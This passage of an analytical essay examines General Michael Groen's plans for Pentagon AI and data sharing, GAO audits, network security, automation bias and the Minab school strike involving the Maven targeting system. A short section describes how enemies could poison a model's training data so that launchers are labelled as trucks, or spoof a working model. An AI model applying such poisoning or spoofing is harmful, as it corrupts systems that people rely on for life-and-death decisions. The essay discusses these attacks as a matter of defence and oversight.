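The result that best supports Groen's case concerns supply. Planners at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used to collect information from operations and logistics staffs separately and combine it in documents and slides. GAO found that after the Pentagon's AI office joined two large data systems, planners could immediately see the supply problems in a plan and adjust it. This is similar to the artillery example, but for a whole region. Several commands have adopted the tool.

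Central Command also told GAO that it could now identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. This figure is harder to judge because it does not measure whether the extra targets were correctly identified or worth hitting.

### Have the pieces joined up?

GAO concluded in April 2025 that the services and commands were still pursuing their projects "largely in isolation". It listed separate data-sharing efforts at eight combatant commands, and officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. Those who ran successful experiments had not shared their lessons widely, so other units risked solving the same problems again. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regarded the original goal of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic.

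The department had spent years writing strategies and plans for CJADC2, and in October 2024 it defined 12 functions that the systems should perform. GAO still found no framework for steering investments or measuring progress. It recommended that the department create such a framework, share lessons and tackle the main obstacles. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open.

Critics disagree about whether more control should come from the top. In *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*, written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, Sharp and Hacker (2023) argued that good software often comes from messy experiments. They warned that if officials pick winners too soon, they may lose useful ideas and turn the services against the whole effort. Their argument supports Groen's preference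 for building from the bottom up.

Sharp and Hacker doubted that the funding for JADC2 matched its ambition, though. They put the 2024 budget request at between $1.4 billion and $3.5 billion. The lower figure was less than 0.2 percent of the department's spending.

They expected uneven progress, which can make the force as a whole less safe even when each service improves its own equipment. In 1994, Air Force F-15s shot down two Army helicopters over northern Iraq, partly because the fighters' newer radios were incompatible with the helicopters' older ones.

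Groen's plan therefore needed both firm rules about data and freedom to build tools. He told Breaking Defense that the "magic words" were "enterprise governance". But the JAIC could only run a steering group and help the Joint Staff coordinate standards. Work wanted to go further, giving extra resources to organizations that followed the department's direction and penalizing those that did not.

The Department of War (2026) moved toward Work's approach in an order of 9 January, which gave every part of the department 30 days to deliver catalogs listing its data and how to access it. The AI office that replaced the JAIC gained authority to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. Anyone who refuses the office's requests has seven days to justify the refusal to a senior official. In a speech about the order, Defense Secretary Pete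 Hegseth said that "data hoarding is now a national security risk" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

Groen never had such powers as director. But the department had already required these catalogs in May 2021, while he ran the JAIC, and the new deadline suggests that the first demand was not enough. It is unclear whether everyone met the February 2026 deadline. The AI office has acted on other parts of the January orders, for instance by moving a policy search tool to the department's main AI platform in June (CDAO, 2026). In July the Navy Department approved its own data and AI strategy, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). That strategy could help it share data or become one more separate plan.

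Even a complete set of catalogs would be only a start. The supply officer can learn from a catalog that there are two counts of Battery B's shells, but someone still has to decide which count to trust.

### When the enemy attacks the network

Groen often compared the military with business. In April 2021 he said that everything a large online shopping network does, from recommending products to delivering them, has a military parallel. Unlike an online shop, however, a military has to operate while an enemy attacks it. In the artillery example, an enemy could jam B's radio so that its shell count stops updating, or fake satellite navigation signals so that the convoy appears on the wrong road. The data might still show plenty of fuel at a depot that had been destroyed. If the enemy broke into the network, it would find the location of every gun and truck.

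Groen called security the JAIC's top priority and probably its largest effort, and said no system would ever be perfect. Critics doubted that protecting the network would be enough.

In *The Siren Song*, Metrick (2023) argued that the United States needs small groups of units that share as little data as possible and can fight without calling headquarters, because China plans to attack the network. In his example, a missile flies at six times the speed of sound toward a target 1,000 nautical miles away that moves every 20 minutes on average. The strike fails more than half the time if data and command add five minutes, but succeeds more than three-quarters of the time if they add one minute.

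The missile's flight takes at least 15 minutes, so the longer delay brings the total to about 20 minutes, which is when the target tends to leave. Metrick's large gain depends on that coincidence. If the target leaves at random, after 20 minutes on average, cutting the delay raises the chance of success from about 37 percent to 45 percent. The example also illustrates the drawbacks of delay more than those of data. Groen wanted to cut the same minutes by having machines pass on what people now relay by hand. The two men's real disagreement is about what will still work under attack, and on that question Metrick's advice is safer.

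Just as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack through the central system that managed Viasat's satellite modems disabled many of them, including some that Ukraine's military used. Modern War Institute's *A Solution Desperately Seeking Problems* treats this as a warning about relying on one system. Groen's plan to link several separate environments is less exposed than a single network would be, but permissions and software that pass easily between them could help an attack spread.

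Yet Ukraine responded by sharing more data. Its forces use Delta, an online map that combines reports from drones, satellites and observers. Volunteers began the project years before the invasion, and the government formally adopted it in 2023, which is close to the bottom-up growth Groen hoped for. Ukraine allowed Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of most Russian missiles. Hackers have targeted its users instead, with messages disguised as security updates.

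Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, expects the side with more data and a better understanding of it to gain the advantage. But joining AI systems together takes years, even in a country at war. Tsvok told Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, that the systems would only eventually merge into one network overseeing the battlefield. He expected a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years, if the fighting lasts.

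Ukraine has shown that an army can keep using shared data under heavy jamming, but its troops are fighting at home, where they can use cables and mobile phone networks as well as satellites. American forces near Taiwan would depend much more on satellites and long radio links across the ocean, so they would need tools that show how old each figure is and keep working from the last good copy of the data when the connection drops.

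## What did he want to leave to human judgment?

The network Groen wanted would collect far more data than any commander could read, so software would have to sort it, but he wanted people to keep making the decisions. At the November 2020 conference that Breaking Defense covered, he said the department had to think through "how the machine is queuing up decisions for humans to make". In the artillery example, software would detect that Battery B was running low and prompt the supply officer to decide where to send the convoy.

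Groen said that how much work officers hand over to machines "really comes down to our comfort with autonomy", and he set no fixed limit. An army might let software reorder fuel on its own long before it let software pick a target. But comfort is a poor measure of safety, because people grow comfortable with tools that haven't failed them yet.

### Ethics, testing and the off switch

Groen told the same conference that the department had to go back to its ethical principles to guard against the rapid escalation he feared from misused AI. The five principles the Pentagon had adopted that February require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Groen pointed to the last, which means that the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that starts to behave in ways nobody intended.

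An off switch is harder to use in a crisis than this suggests. Suppose two fleets face each other, and each has software that recommends responses. One program classifies a routine maneuver as preparation for an attack and recommends launching aircraft. The other fleet's program then classifies the launch the same way. Both programs may be working as designed, so neither commander sees a malfunction. If a commander does suspect one and switches the software off, the staff has to go back to phones and email and, by Groen's own argument about tempo, will fall behind. Switching the software off is a realistic option only if the staff has practiced working without it.

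Groen's second safeguard was testing. According to Rev's transcript, he said in April 2021 that a "rock solid ethical baseline" drove the department's testing, its policy and ultimately its trust in its AI. The JAIC's specialists would set standards and best practices, but organizations that wanted to start using the tools would do much of the testing.

He also worried that enemies would attack the algorithms themselves. When he called security his top priority at that briefing, he meant security against people who interfere with algorithms or "spoof" them, as well as against ordinary hackers. Robert Work added the danger of poisoned data. While a program is learning, an enemy might slip in pictures of its own missile launchers labeled as trucks, so that the finished program ignores launchers. Spoofing happens later, when the enemy disguises a launcher so that a sound program takes it for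 a truck. Work wanted teams to keep attacking the department's own databases to find the weak points before an enemy does.

Human approval protects against only some of these tricks. An officer who looks at the picture can refuse to fire if the software has labeled a truck as a launcher, but the officer may never see the picture if a real launcher was labeled as a truck.

### Generative AI could wait

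Groen was cautious about generative AI, which produces text or images. In 2023 he said the Pentagon could experiment with it, but "practically it's still years away", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*. Jack Shanahan, his predecessor at the JAIC, called generative AI's tendency to produce false information "a showstopper for intelligence".

Groen and Shanahan had both found errors in AI-generated biographies of themselves. ChatGPT summarized Groen's views on AI fairly well but got his birthplace, his college and the year he entered the service wrong. Groen suspected that it had mixed up his details with those of other Michaels and Marines on the internet. Shanahan's biography wrongly included a career as a fighter pilot.

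Groen wanted the department to start with narrow systems that each do one job, such as tracking inventories or planning deliveries. He expected generative AI to become valuable later, because anyone can question it in plain English and it can connect subjects that specialized programs keep apart. He compared the narrow systems to pilings in a river, which must be in place before anyone can lay a bridge across them. In January 2025 he told The Cipher Brief that many Americans were "still fixated on the large language models", the technology behind chatbots, and were ignoring wider uses of AI.

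The department gave its staff AI tools while much of the data that Groen wanted to connect first was still in separate systems. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for using commercial chatbots, and by September 2026 it reported more than two million users in a single week. That figure doesn't show whether people use the tools for travel forms or for war plans.

Language models are now used in targeting too. The Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. By March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was working with it to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Claude did not directly create targets, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. The estimate of "years away" was about right, though it took less than three years.

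Some of Groen's reasons for caution are weaker now than when he gave them. He later said that language models "suck" at spatial puzzles, such as working out which colored block lies under another, but current models handle these far better. Newer chatbots can also look up an official biography before they answer, which prevents many of the errors he and Shanahan found. They still make mistakes, and the answers they look up depend on the quality of the source they find.

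### The mind on a pedestal

After he retired, Groen gave his fullest account of how to divide work between humans and machines in *Knowledge to understanding and how to get there*, a podcast episode from the defense intelligence company Janes. He wanted to put the commander's mind "on a pedestal", above the filing and recall that take up much of a headquarters' day.

Groen's model for human judgment was the staff meetings in Iraq, where he would say what he thought a report meant and Mattis would disagree because of something else he had seen. A sighting of three enemy tanks was only a fact, but by arguing about it they might work out that the tanks belonged to a battalion that had taken losses the day before and was probably short of ammunition.

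Groen thought machines could keep a commander at that level of understanding all day, whereas the old routine offered briefings at nine and three. The commander could then plan several moves ahead. If an ambush would probably push the enemy down a certain road, the commander could prepare a second ambush there. Groen called this the "Jurassic Park School of Intelligence", after the scene in which a hunter stalking a velociraptor finds one right beside him. The enemy would face a new dilemma each time it thought it had solved the last one.

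Groen wanted to leave one task in particular to people: judging how far to trust a source. An intelligence officer who distrusts a source can discount what it reports, and Groen said that an AI "can't really do that". This now seems too strong. A program can give less weight to a source that someone has rated unreliable, and a language model can point out that a report contradicts five others. But neither can use a doubt that nobody has written down, such as an officer's memory that an informant exaggerated last month.

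Groen was less clear about how much the commander should know about the machine. If the software shows there is enough ammunition, he said, the commander can move on: "I don't need to know how or why". Later in the conversation he said he would not send a commander into the South China Sea without knowing exactly what the machine was doing "underneath the hood". The two remarks are consistent only if someone else on the staff has that knowledge and the commander trusts them. Even then, no one on the staff could know exactly what a language model was doing, because its makers cannot fully trace how it reaches an answer.

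It also matters which person does the judging. Groen imagined platoon leaders who see the same data as their general and can work out why the general gave an order. Sean Corbett, one of the hosts, warned that a general who has the platoon's data may be tempted to run the platoon. His co-host Harry Kemsley told of a very senior officer in the former Yugoslavia who kept ordering an F-16 pilot to bomb a tank. The officer could see the tank by other means, but the pilot's rules required him to see it with his own eyes, and cloud blocked his view.

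### Who chooses what the commander sees?

If 400 reports reach a headquarters in an hour and the software shows the commander ten, the commander may weigh those ten wisely and still misjudge the situation because one of the other 390 contradicts them.

Human staffs filter information too, as Groen's officers did when they chose what went on their charts in Iraq. But Mattis could question Groen and learn what he had left out, and another division's intelligence officer would have had different blind spots. If every headquarters uses the same software, they may all miss the same thing.

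The choice of what to queue up also affects which questions a commander thinks about. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes will bring victory, he said. American forces had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by the end of the first month. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting in November. Groen is hardly to blame for this, since he warned in 2020 against thinking about AI mainly as a way to hit targets.

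Even when people see the right information, they may defer to the machine's advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the adviser was described as highly tested. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so trained officers might behave differently. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could increase over-reliance, and GenAI.mil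 has given the department many users who know a little about AI.

### The school in Minab

On 16 September 2026 a bipartisan human rights body of the US House held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutions, and none represented the Pentagon, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to step in.

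Feldstein, one of the witnesses, later told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. The scale of the Iran campaign makes this believable, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But many people can check targets at once. If each check took half an hour, a thousand would take 500 hours of work, or 21 people on duty around the clock. Buildings also don't move, so staff can check most of them before a war begins. A shortage of time is therefore a better explanation for mistakes about moving missile launchers than for a mistake about a school.

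In the campaign's worst known mistake, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. UN-backed experts also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported.

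The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show a wall between them by 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times. Anyone who looked for current information about the building could have learned that it was a school.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target. They also said that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which it linked partly to staff cuts. It did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. The retired general David Petraeus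 said in October that he believed a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes noted that this was his own assessment.

In March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The two accounts are compatible if the mistake began in an old record and the software passed it on. It is harder to tell whether people would have checked the record more carefully without the software's recommendation. The Pentagon's findings might show this, but the department had still not released them in late November.

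According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform itself had repeatedly warned staff to recheck outdated intelligence, and that people ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". If that is true, it reverses Groen's remark about doubtful sources, because the software flagged the doubtful intelligence and people dismissed it. An off switch would not have helped either, since the software was working as its designers intended.

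### People make these mistakes too

Staffs without AI have made terrible errors under pressure. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computer had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Groen hoped machines would relieve this kind of confusion, but displaying the correct data may not be enough to prevent it.

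Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He told O'Connor that AI could speed up such errors if it just copied what staffs already do. He cared less about whether a person or a machine made the decision than about whether anyone checked the results afterwards. He added that militaries don't get AI tools with features to protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

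Since Minab, Central Command, the Maven office and the software company Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarized a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also use more public information, which in Minab would have included the school's website.

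These changes support Groen's view that better data can prevent mistakes, but they also expose a weakness in the idea of authoritative data. The record on the school was wrong even though it came from a source that everyone had agreed to trust. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times story. That may help explain why nobody corrected the record. Maven can warn an analyst that a record looks old, but it still cannot correct the official database by itself. Someone must have the time to investigate and the authority to take the building off the list.
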